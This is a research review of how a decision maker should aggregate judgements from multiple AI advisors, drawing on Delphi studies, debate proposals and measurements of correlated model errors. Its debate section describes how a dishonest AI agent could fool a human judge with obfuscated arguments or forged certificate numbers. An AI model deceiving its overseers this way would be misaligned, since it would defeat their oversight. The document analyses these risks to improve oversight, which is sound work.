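The experiment most favourable to discussion used numerical estimates, where one might expect people to do best by answering separately. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, recruited 5,180 people in the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Working alone, everyone first wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, which tried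 to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of the first answers from all 1,400 people in the groups with complete data. Time to reconsider does not explain this improvement, because on the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%.

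The groups also seem to have done more than combine numbers. Navajas and colleagues found that the agreed answers were more accurate than those produced by any of seven simple rules for combining the same people's first answers, including taking the median and following the most confident member. When they repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students, the students rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" highest of six possible accounts of how they had reached agreement. These results challenge the view that the official should just collect separate estimates and take the median.

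But one group's agreed answer was not significantly better than the average of its five members' first answers, and the average of two groups' agreed answers was not significantly better than the average of their ten members' first answers. The advantage appeared with three groups and became clearer with four. Discussion had made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups, so averaging across several groups could cancel errors that a single group could not.

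An official whose three advisors confer has only one group. To copy the arrangement that worked in Buenos Aires, the official would need several panels that each discuss the question without seeing the other panels' discussions. Running several panels of AI models costs little, but panels built from the same models could all make the same mistake. The Buenos Aires groups consisted of different people, who also had no reason to mislead each other about the Eiffel Tower.

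### Claims that a rival can rebut

The remaining mechanism does not need honest advisors. Courts have long relied on each side to reveal what the other would prefer to hide. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when this works. In its model, the parties want to influence a decision maker and can provide only verifiable information, so they can withhold a document but cannot forge one.

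Suppose one advisor wants the site approved and another wants it closed. If the site is dangerous, the advisor that wants it closed will produce page 14, and if it is safe, the other will produce the valid certificates. Even a naive official can learn the truth, because one advisor always has a reason to provide the missing document. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition for this, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

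Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competing advisors. An official who knows which documents a safe site should have, and who treats a missing one as bad news, can learn a lot from a single biased advisor. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not always enough, though it can be when the advisors' interests are strongly opposed. Two advisors that both lean towards approval do not have opposed interests, even if different companies built them.

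The requirement that information be verifiable is also hard to meet. A language model can invent a certificate number, so the official needs access to the original documents. If advisors can jointly misreport what they know, rivalry between them no longer guarantees anything.

This model also gives less support to mutual visibility than it might seem to, because the official would still learn the truth if the two opposed advisors each handed over their documents without reading the other's. Visibility becomes useful when a claim is accurate but misleading. Suppose one advisor produces a valid certificate that belongs to a different crane. The other advisor can point this out if it sees the claim, but otherwise might not think to mention it.

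### Is it easier to refute a lie than to tell one?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using rebuttal to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI agents receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses. This proposal is the theoretical basis for adversarial debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge, although the original version also lets both agents give the same answer.

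The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first says the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who decided before that reply could have chosen wrongly, so the debate should end only when neither agent can say anything more that would change the judge's mind.

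A single line of argument can be enough for the judge, who never sees most of the possible arguments, if each agent attacks the other's weakest point. Suppose the repair estimate has 1,024 entries, and one advisor states a total that another thinks is false. The first advisor must give a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is false and the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal is also false, and the other advisor points it out. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten halvings they are arguing about one entry, which the official can check. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers.

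They express the power of this procedure in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. Let H be a quick check that the judge can carry out on a question q, with the result 1 for "accept". If one agent makes a statement x and the other replies with y, the first agent can win whenever:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". A judge who can only check one agent's solution can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. A judge of a longer debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the question, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since real agents will not be perfect players and people are not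 algorithms.

Their only experiment was small and had no human judge. An image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing which ones to reveal. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the liar could adapt the lie during the game instead of having to name a false digit in advance. So even someone who wants advisors to argue has a good reason to make them commit to an answer first.

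For an official with three ordinary AI advisors, the argument has several gaps:

- Irving and colleagues propose debate as a way to train AI agents, and their hopes for honesty concern agents that play the game almost perfectly. Asking two existing models to argue does not give them that training.
- The agents must be about equally strong. If one is much stronger, it may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute.
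- The judge must be able to settle the final point of disagreement and accept the result. People may cling to a false belief they already hold, a worry that Irving and colleagues raise themselves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers some reassurance about human judges.
- Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and a debate that narrows to one of them may miss how they add up.

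*Debate update*, which Christiano later wrote with Elizabeth Barnes, describes a more basic difficulty called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest advisor presents a long argument in which every step looks plausible but at least one is wrong, and neither advisor can find the error. If the argument is a structural calculation with 200 steps and one error, the honest advisor may know from other evidence that the building is unsafe but can only guess which step to challenge. 99.5% of the time, the official will check that step and find nothing wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that the original approach could treat one side's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof of the other side's position, and an official who followed that rule here would approve an unsafe building.

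In the original theory of debate, the honest agent might need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest agent can always succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest agent that takes exponentially many. This helps with computations that somebody can write out step by step, but much of a safety report can't be written out that way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote, still has to assume that an agent that does well in the debate game is mostly honest.

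*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also offers some evidence that sincerity helps an advisor persuade. This advantage protects the official from an advisor that argues against what it believes, but an advisor that sincerely believes a false certificate would have it too.

### Which questions suit an exchange

The case for letting advisors answer each other is strong when they have different facts, or when one advisor can show the others a step that they can check. For example, advisors can usefully discuss whether inspection dates agree with delivery records, especially if one has the inspection reports and another has the delivery records. Each can then supply what the other lacks, and the official can verify any contradiction without trusting either of them.

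The case is much weaker for rough estimates, such as the hours of repair work, when nobody has a decisive fact. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) had 100 groups of 20 people discuss such questions in a chatroom for three minutes. Discussion brought the group's average closer to the truth in 54% of the groups, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. When most first estimates were on the same side of the average as the truth, 69% of the groups improved, but otherwise only 40% did. The average also tended to improve when the group's most talkative member started on the same side of it as the truth, but talkative members were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. An official can't use these patterns to decide when to allow a discussion, because they would need to know the answer to tell which side of the average the truth is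 on.

Exchange helps even less with a blind spot that all the advisors share. In the calculation with c and w, it changes the result only when the advisors start out divided, and advisors that always make the same mistakes never start out divided. To catch those mistakes, the official would need an advisor that makes different ones, or an inspector.

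## Private answers first and exchange second, as in the Delphi method

Advisors can answer separately and then confer, and the official loses little as long as someone keeps the first answers. The best-tested version of this is the Delphi method, in which experts give private estimates over several rounds and see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers between rounds.

### How a Delphi study works

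Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes a series of questionnaires "interspersed with controlled opinion feedback", designed to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. They asked the experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their answers after further questionnaires ranged from 167 to 360.

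For the official's repair estimate, a Delphi study would go like this:

1. Each advisor reads the file and privately gives an estimate, with reasons.
2. A coordinator summarises the answers without names. The summary usually gives the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarter of the estimates. It may also give the reasons.
3. Each advisor reads the summary and privately gives a new estimate. In the four-questionnaire version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes, the coordinator invites anyone outside the quartiles to defend or reconsider their answer.
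4. After the last round, the coordinator takes the median of the final estimates, whether or not the advisors agree.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explains how each feature of the method addresses a fault of committees. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant members, who sway a group by talking a lot even though how much someone talks has little to do with how much they know. Controlled feedback cuts out "noise", Dalkey's term for talk that serves members' own interests rather than the problem. Taking the median of the final estimates eases the pressure to conform, because members can still disagree widely at the end and every estimate counts.

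AI advisors have no careers to protect in a meeting, so some of this matters less for them. But the procedure also keeps advisors from answering one after another in the first round, so none of them can start a cascade in that round.

### The accuracy record

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright tallied the results of experiments on Delphi groups. The groups did better than simple averages of separate estimates in twelve studies, worse in two, and equally well in two. They did better than groups that talked freely in five studies, worse in one, and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured procedures.

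It is fairly safe to say that Delphi tends to beat a plain average, but much less safe to say that it beats open discussion. If Delphi were no better than its rival and every study with a winner were a coin flip, it would win at least twelve out of fourteen against the average less than 1% of the time, but at least five out of six against open discussion 11% of the time. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) removed two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical judgements, which cut the score against open discussion to three wins, one loss and two ties. Coin flips would produce at least three wins out of four 31% of the time.

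The number of wins also doesn't show how large they were. In Dalkey's experiments at RAND in 1968, students answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Feedback moved the group's median closer to the truth on 89 of 220 questions, moved it further away on 51, and didn't move it on 80. Dalkey calls this the basic outcome of the series but admits the improvement is "not particularly impressive".

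Graefe and Armstrong compared four methods using 227 students in 44 groups, with eleven groups per method. Some groups met and talked. Others used Delphi, or a prediction market, in which people trade contracts and the price serves as the group's estimate. The rest were nominal groups, whose members estimate alone, discuss, then estimate alone again. Every group gave percentage answers to ten factual questions. None of the eight specialists who made predictions beforehand expected meetings to beat any of the structured methods. The four methods did not differ significantly overall. Delphi beat meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight, while prediction markets did worse than meetings on three. Delphi was also more accurate than the average of separate estimates, while nominal groups and markets hardly improved on that average.

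So the official can expect a small gain in accuracy from a Delphi panel, at least on questions like these. It is harder to say whether the gain would extend to a safety report. Rowe and Wright warn that laboratory versions differ from the original idea of Delphi, for example in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they get. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, adds that few validation studies exist and that they often leave out the relevant conditions.

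The choice of questions is a bigger problem. Graefe and Armstrong deliberately picked questions on which no participant was likely to have special knowledge, and Dalkey's almanac questions were similar. The Delphi experiments have hardly tested the case where the argument for exchange is strongest, which is when one advisor has a fact that the others lack. If only one advisor has seen page 14, a Delphi panel could do far better than these experiments suggest, or worse if that advisor sees the median and changes its answer to match.

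### More accurate, or only more agreed?

The standard objection to Delphi is that it produces agreement, which is mistaken for accuracy. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique that RAND itself published, concludes that conventional Delphi is unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The bomb study makes the objection hard to dismiss. The highest answer was a hundred times the lowest at first and only about twice the lowest at the end, but nobody could check whether the experts had moved towards the right number.

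Dalkey's almanac questions had known answers, so his data show more about why people changed their minds. He divided the members of each group into "holdouts", who kept their first estimate, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first estimates tended to be more accurate. If the swingers move towards the group's average, they pull it towards the holdouts' estimates and usually towards the truth. Estimates in Becker's networks improved for a similar reason.

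This mechanism can improve the mean of the estimates without improving the median. Say the site needs 100 hours of repairs and five advisors estimate 90, 105, 110, 150 and 190. The median is 110 and the mean is 129. After reading the median, the advisors at 105 and 110 keep their estimates and the other three each move halfway towards it, to 100, 130 and 150. The mean improves to 119. The median is still 110, because no estimate has crossed it, but the range has shrunk from 100 hours to 50. An official who uses the median gets the same number as before, but has more confidence in it, without good reason, because the estimates are closer together.

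The median can improve only if somebody crosses it, and a wish to be near the middle is not enough to make anyone do that. Dalkey found that how far people moved depended mainly on their distance from the median, but among people at the same distance, those further from the truth moved more. He describes a strong "pull of the median" and a weak pull of the true answer. The panellists apparently had some knowledge that they had not used in their first estimates but did use in the second round. This only partly answers Sackman, because the pull of the median, which produces agreement, was much stronger.

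Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". In the first round, the average error grew in proportion to the spread of the estimates, so a wide spread was a useful warning. In the second round, the same spread came with a larger error. An official who had learned from first-round answers how much to trust a panel with a 50-hour spread would therefore put too much trust in a second-round panel with the same spread.

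Feedback also tended to do harm when the first median was very close to the truth, because almost any change made it worse. Dalkey suggests skipping the later rounds on such questions if one could identify them. Errors were small on average when the first-round spread was narrow, so the official could start by asking for an exchange only when the private estimates are far apart. This would save money on easy questions, but it would not catch a mistake that all the advisors share.

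### Feeding back numbers or reasons

Dalkey found that including reasons in the feedback, as many Delphi studies do, did not make estimates more accurate, although one would expect it to help because an advisor can check a reason but not a bare number. The test compared two groups. In one, people whose second answers fell outside the middle half of the group's first answers explained themselves, and everyone read a summary of the explanations before the third round. The other group received only medians and quartiles. In an earlier experiment that also fed back reasons, the answers were best in the second round and then got worse, but there was no comparison group to show whether the reasons caused the decline.

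I would not conclude from this that reasons are useless.

Someone guessing the number of telephones in Africa can explain their reasoning, but nobody else can check it against a record. Other advisors can check the forged date on page 14, and the almanac experiments contain no reasons of that kind. Exchanging numbers may therefore be enough for the repair estimate, but the main point of the exchange about the report's verdict is to share reasons.

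Sharing the panel's median also carries a risk that sharing reasons does not, because panellists can simply move their estimates toward it. Dalkey proposed weaker feedback, such as telling people only their percentile, and planned to test it in later experiments. An advisor who learns that its estimate is higher than 80% of the panel's has a reason to reconsider it without being given a figure to copy.

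Asking for ranges may also help. In one of Dalkey's experiments, 30 people gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each of 20 questions. Between rounds, the median of the middle estimates improved on ten questions, stayed the same on nine and got worse on one, a larger gain than in any other experiment in the series. The experiment had no control group, so the gain may not be due entirely to the format.

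### Open discussion between two private estimates

Exchanging written summaries is slow, and an advisor cannot ask what a summary means. Some procedures therefore put an open discussion between the two private estimates. Examples include nominal groups and the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Anca Hanea and colleagues set out in 2017. In IDEA, experts first study the question and privately record an estimate. They then compare and discuss their estimates, and each privately records a second one. The coordinator combines the second estimates, so the experts do not have to reach a consensus.

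This arrangement appeals to the official because an advisor can challenge a claim and get an answer straight away. If one advisor says the date on page 14 is forged, another can ask whether the crane might have been on site earlier, and the first can look up the delivery record. Both still give their final verdicts in private.

The older evidence on this design is mixed. Graefe and Armstrong cite one study in which nominal groups were more accurate than Delphi and two that found no difference. In Dalkey's experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, revised their answers after seeing the medians and quartiles, then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered again. Numerical feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. Discussion improved it on nine and worsened it on eight, so it added little and may have undone some of the earlier gain.

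Dalkey also reports a study by Campbell on forecasts of economic indices. When groups that had already been through a Delphi exercise met to discuss some of the indices, their forecasts got worse in seven of nine cases, while those of groups that had worked without any set procedure improved in six of nine. The number of cases is very small, but the results fit the idea that discussion helps less after a structured exchange. None of these experiments gave a decisive document to only one participant, the situation in which live discussion ought to help most.

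### Delphi panels of AI models

A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months. AI panellists make the method quick enough to use on a single safety report. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models to estimate how likely the individual claims in a safety case are to be true. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, so the panel's task is close to the official's.

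Small errors matter a great deal in such an argument. Barrett and colleagues looked at a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. If the advisors put each at 97% instead, confidence in the whole falls to 81%.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports the most detailed test of AI panellists. Tobias Lorenz, who is not the Lorenz of the Zurich experiment, and Fritz gave one language model several personas, such as a malware analyst, a compliance officer and a former intelligence analyst. Each persona separately wrote an estimate and its reasons. Another model, acting as mediator, summarised the numbers and the main arguments for higher and lower values without attributing them. The personas then revised their answers after seeing only this summary, whereas models in an unstructured debate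 usually read each other's full answers.

Lorenz and Fritz asked panels of AI personas to predict how often particular AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average. These tests used a single round, in which five personas answered separately and the researchers averaged their answers. The results therefore support asking AI models for separate estimates, but they don't show whether exchanging answers improves those estimates.

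The two-round studies concern quantities that nobody can observe, such as the chance that a criminal with AI help writes working malware, so Lorenz and Fritz could compare their panels only with human experts. Those experts are an imprecise standard, since two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 points on the malware question.

### Personas and base models

A human Delphi panel gets its variety from people with different training and experience. With AI, the official can try to create variety by giving one model several personas or by using several base models, meaning separately trained models such as GPT and Claude. Lorenz and Fritz compared the two on a set of questions about ransomware:

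| What differed between the panellists | Average difference in round one | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, on the same base model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Base model, with the same persona | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

The personas disagreed half as much as the base models did, and one round of feedback removed most of that disagreement. Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panels' average answers on the malware question by only two to three points.

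A rough calculation shows what such differences could mean for independence. If two advisors' errors have the same variance σ² and correlation r, and d² is the average squared difference between their estimates, then:

d² = 2σ²(1 − r), so r = 1 − d² / (2σ²)

If an advisor is typically off by 5 points, roughly as in the cybersecurity tests, then the 2.4-point difference between two personas on one model implies an error correlation of 0.88, and the 4.8-point difference between two base models implies 0.54. By the effective-number formula, the two personas would count as 1.06 independent advisors and the two base models as 1.3. These figures are only a rough guide, because the 5 points come from a different task and the reported differences are not averages of squares. Still, they suggest that an official who consults five personas of one model gets little more than one independent advisor.

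The last figure in the table, 4.4 points, comes from panels that each ran on one base model, so the GPT panellists never read a summary of Claude's estimates, or the other way round. It shows that a difference between base models survives when the exchange stays within each panel, but not that base models resist feedback better than personas do. A mixed panel might well have converged. The panels resemble the separate discussion groups in Buenos Aires, except that each panel ran on a different base model.

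Lorenz and Fritz consider the first-round spread and disagreement between base models better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. Even in the first round, the spread within a panel showed only which questions were most uncertain, not how uncertain they were. Feedback then narrowed the spread further without adding any new evidence. If the personas start 2.4 points apart and end 0.5 points apart, the official should not conclude that the answer has become five times as certain. Human experts also moved towards the panel's average, but the AI panellists often mentioned that average in their reasons and the humans did not.

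The written reasons also revealed that panellists had misread a question about the size of a ransomware payment. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. In both AI panels, four of the five panellists started from the product of the two, about $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. Feedback did not correct the mistake, since most of the panel had made it. Lorenz and Fritz noticed it in the reasons, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human experts' median. Here the reasons helped the people in charge more than they helped the other panellists, which is an argument for showing the official the original reasons and not only the mediator's summary.

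### Claims that disappear between rounds

A summary can also lose information. In *Beyond Final Outcomes*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual claims while five AI agents discussed 40 short news items under five procedures. These were free discussion, nominal groups, Delphi, Policy Delphi and brainwriting. Policy Delphi maps out positions and the reasons for them. In brainwriting, each agent passes an anonymous note to the next, and no agent sees everything. The researchers ran each structured procedure in a bare version and in a full version that added instructions, such as to preserve minority views or give reasons on both sides.

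| Procedure | Distinct claims: bare | Distinct claims: full | Source information kept: bare | Source information kept: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 13.5 | – | 0.71 | – |
| Nominal group | 10.4 | 13.2 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Delphi | 10.9 | 14.9 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Policy Delphi | 10.6 | 16.5 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Brainwriting | 14.3 | 18.2 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The scores for source information range from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agents' statements still contained everything in the original news item.

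Bare Delphi kept slightly more of the source than free discussion did, but the agents ended up with fewer distinct claims. In the bare versions of Delphi, Policy Delphi and the nominal group, the number of distinct claims fell by about a third over four stages. With the extra instructions, the agents made more distinct claims on average but dropped more of the original facts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that new details displaced old ones because each agent had limited writing space.

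The study did not measure whether the claims were true, so more claims are not necessarily better. About nine out of ten claims went beyond the news item, which is unsurprising because the agents had to discuss causes and consequences. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model well behind current ones.

The agents saw the news item only at the first stage of each discussion and had to rely on notes and earlier statements after that. An advisor in the same position could lose the information on page 14 because no other advisor had mentioned it. The official can give every advisor the whole safety report again before it revises its answer, which takes little effort and lets it check the others' claims against the original.

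## How far separate AI models make the same mistakes

How much the official gains by keeping the advisors apart depends on how far their mistakes already coincide.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel much like the official's. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, separately judged which of two chatbot responses was better. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56 on one set of 400 comparisons and 0.60 on another set of 300. The three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones under the effective-number formula.

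Few published figures can go into that formula so directly, because researchers measure shared mistakes in several ways.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Accurate advisors agree a lot simply because they are both right. If two independent advisors each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right, they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore build on a score that takes out chance agreement:

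score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two advisors above score 0. Two advisors who are each right 70% of the time would agree only 58% of the time by chance, so the same 82% agreement gives them a score of 0.57. Putting the agreement rate of 0.82 into the effective-number formula would make the two pairs look equally redundant, although the first pair is fully independent.

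On yes-or-no questions, this score equals the error correlation when the two advisors are equally accurate, but not otherwise. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoids this problem by marking each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlating the models' marks, which gives the figure the formula requires.

When a question has more than two possible answers, models can give different wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This measure leaves out how often both are wrong. If two models erred independently but always chose the same wrong answer when both erred, their agreement when wrong would be 100% and their error correlation would be zero. The measure is useless for a verdict of "sound" or "unsound", because two wrong advisors always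 give the same answer.

When models estimate a quantity, such as the hours of repair work, researchers can correlate their residuals (each model's answer minus the true one). Kim and colleagues did this with 20 models that rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, treating human ratings as the truth. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. This figure may overstate the shared error, because any mistake in a human rating enters every model's residual.

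Models also have habits that make their answers match. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, showed models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No choice was right, but some pairs of models matched more often than chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, allowed for such habits by calculating how often two models would share a wrong answer if each kept its usual mix of wrong options but spread them randomly over the questions. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the expected rate was 38% and the actual rate was 71%, but the sample was small: they gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong.

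### More accurate models share more of their mistakes

Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

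They then looked for features that predict this agreement. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement was only 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger one, the same company added 7 points, the same architecture 8, and higher accuracy about 5. Models from different companies can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

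Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Their measure uses the probability that a model gives to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

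Hossain and colleagues' results fit the trend. On the 400 comparisons, five small open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) were right 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20. The GPT, Claude and Grok panel was right 92% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56.

Some of the trend may come from faulty answer keys, which affect accurate models most. Suppose three advisors are independently wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and the key is wrong on 3%. On that 3%, the test marks correct answers as mistakes. The advisors then appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.33, although their real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels, and the measured correlation hardly changed. But they used their small models, which were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference. The high correlations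 between the best models are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

Shared mistakes also matter when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). If the contractor drafted the safety report with a model similar to the official's advisors, the advisors may well overlook the report's mistakes.

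### What a correlation of 0.6 does to a panel of three

If three advisors are each right with probability p and their errors have correlation r, then:

share of reports on which they split = 3p(1 − p)(1 − r)

With p = 70%, independent advisors split on 63% of reports. At a correlation of 0.6, they split on only 25%.

The correlation does not settle how often the majority is right. That also depends on whether splits tend to have one advisor wrong or two. A simple assumption is that on a share r of the reports all three give the same verdict, right 70% of the time, and on the rest they answer independently:

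| Error correlation | Advisors split | Majority is right | Unanimous verdict is right | Effective number of advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 78.4% | 93% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 76.7% | 84% | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 38% | 75.0% | 78% | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 73.4% | 74% | 1.4 |

At 0.6, consulting three advisors instead of one raises accuracy by 3.4 points, and a unanimous verdict is hardly more reliable than a single opinion.

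Real panels can do worse than this. When one advisor of three is wrong, the majority is right and the average advisor scores two thirds, so voting gains a third. When two are wrong, voting loses a third. When they are unanimous, it makes no difference. This gives an exact rule:

majority accuracy = average accuracy + (share with one wrong − share with two wrong) / 3

On Hossain and colleagues' set of 300 comparisons, the GPT, Claude and Grok panel averaged 71%, close to the official's advisors. If the models had been independent, their majority would have been right almost 80% of the time, but it was right only 68% of the time. By the rule above, splits with two models wrong must have outnumbered splits with one wrong by about 9 percentage points. Since a panel with this correlation splits on about a quarter of the items, the outvoted model was right roughly twice as often as the two that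 outvoted it. The set is small and its "right" answers are disputable human preferences, but an official with such a panel still should not settle a split by counting votes.

When advisors' estimates are already highly correlated, they also have less independence to lose by seeing each other's answers. If an exchange raises the correlation between three advisors' estimates from 0.6 to 0.9, it would have to cut each advisor's error variance by 21% to keep their average as accurate as before.

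### When many models vote

A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. Kohli asked nine models, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. *From Small to Large* (2026) covers medical questions and *Hidden Clones* (2026) questions about images. In all of them the vote at best roughly matched the best single model:

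| Source and task | Models | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Kohli, sentence inference, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence inference, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *From Small to Large*, medicine | 12 | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| *Hidden Clones*, images | 17 | 86.7% | 86.3% |

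Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models, which averaged about 75%, and a majority vote beat 11 of them. An official who has no record of how the advisors perform on safety reports would do better with the vote than with a model picked at random. The paper's conclusion that majority voting does not help is therefore too strong, because an official can choose the best model only if they already know which one it is.

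They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. The figure is almost no evidence of knowledge that a better method could extract, because each question had four options, and 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

More sophisticated ways of combining models' votes have not helped much so far. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested five methods, including weighting answers by the models' stated confidence, with five open models answering questions such as forecasts. None gave a consistent gain over a single answer, though the question sets were small (35 to 100 questions each). Kohli weighted the nine models by their known accuracy and recovered little of what was lost to shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, is an exception. Its panel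 of 21 judge configurations beat every individual judge, even though the panel was worth only 2.6 independent votes.

Agreement among models is still evidence that they are correct, but weaker evidence than it seems. In Kohli's first set, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and the majority was right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. If the models had been independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

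On harder questions, agreement can be much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Ding analysed 265,000 answers, 50 from each model on each question. On most graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models will get more of these questions right, but the result is a reason not to ask one model three times and count matching answers as three separate opinions.

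### Which kinds of variety help

The obvious reply is that a more varied panel would restore independence. This depends on what varies.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one would expect. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. Kohli found correlations of 0.39 across model families and 0.44 within them, and the most correlated pair was a Claude and a Gemini model, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of independent models from 2.2 to 1.9. Manrique and colleagues found that Claude Opus's answers were more like Gemini's than Claude Sonnet's. *SynthAVE* reports a larger benefit from mixing families, with correlations of 0.34 across families and 0.53 within them. Choosing advisors from three companies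 is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make them independent.

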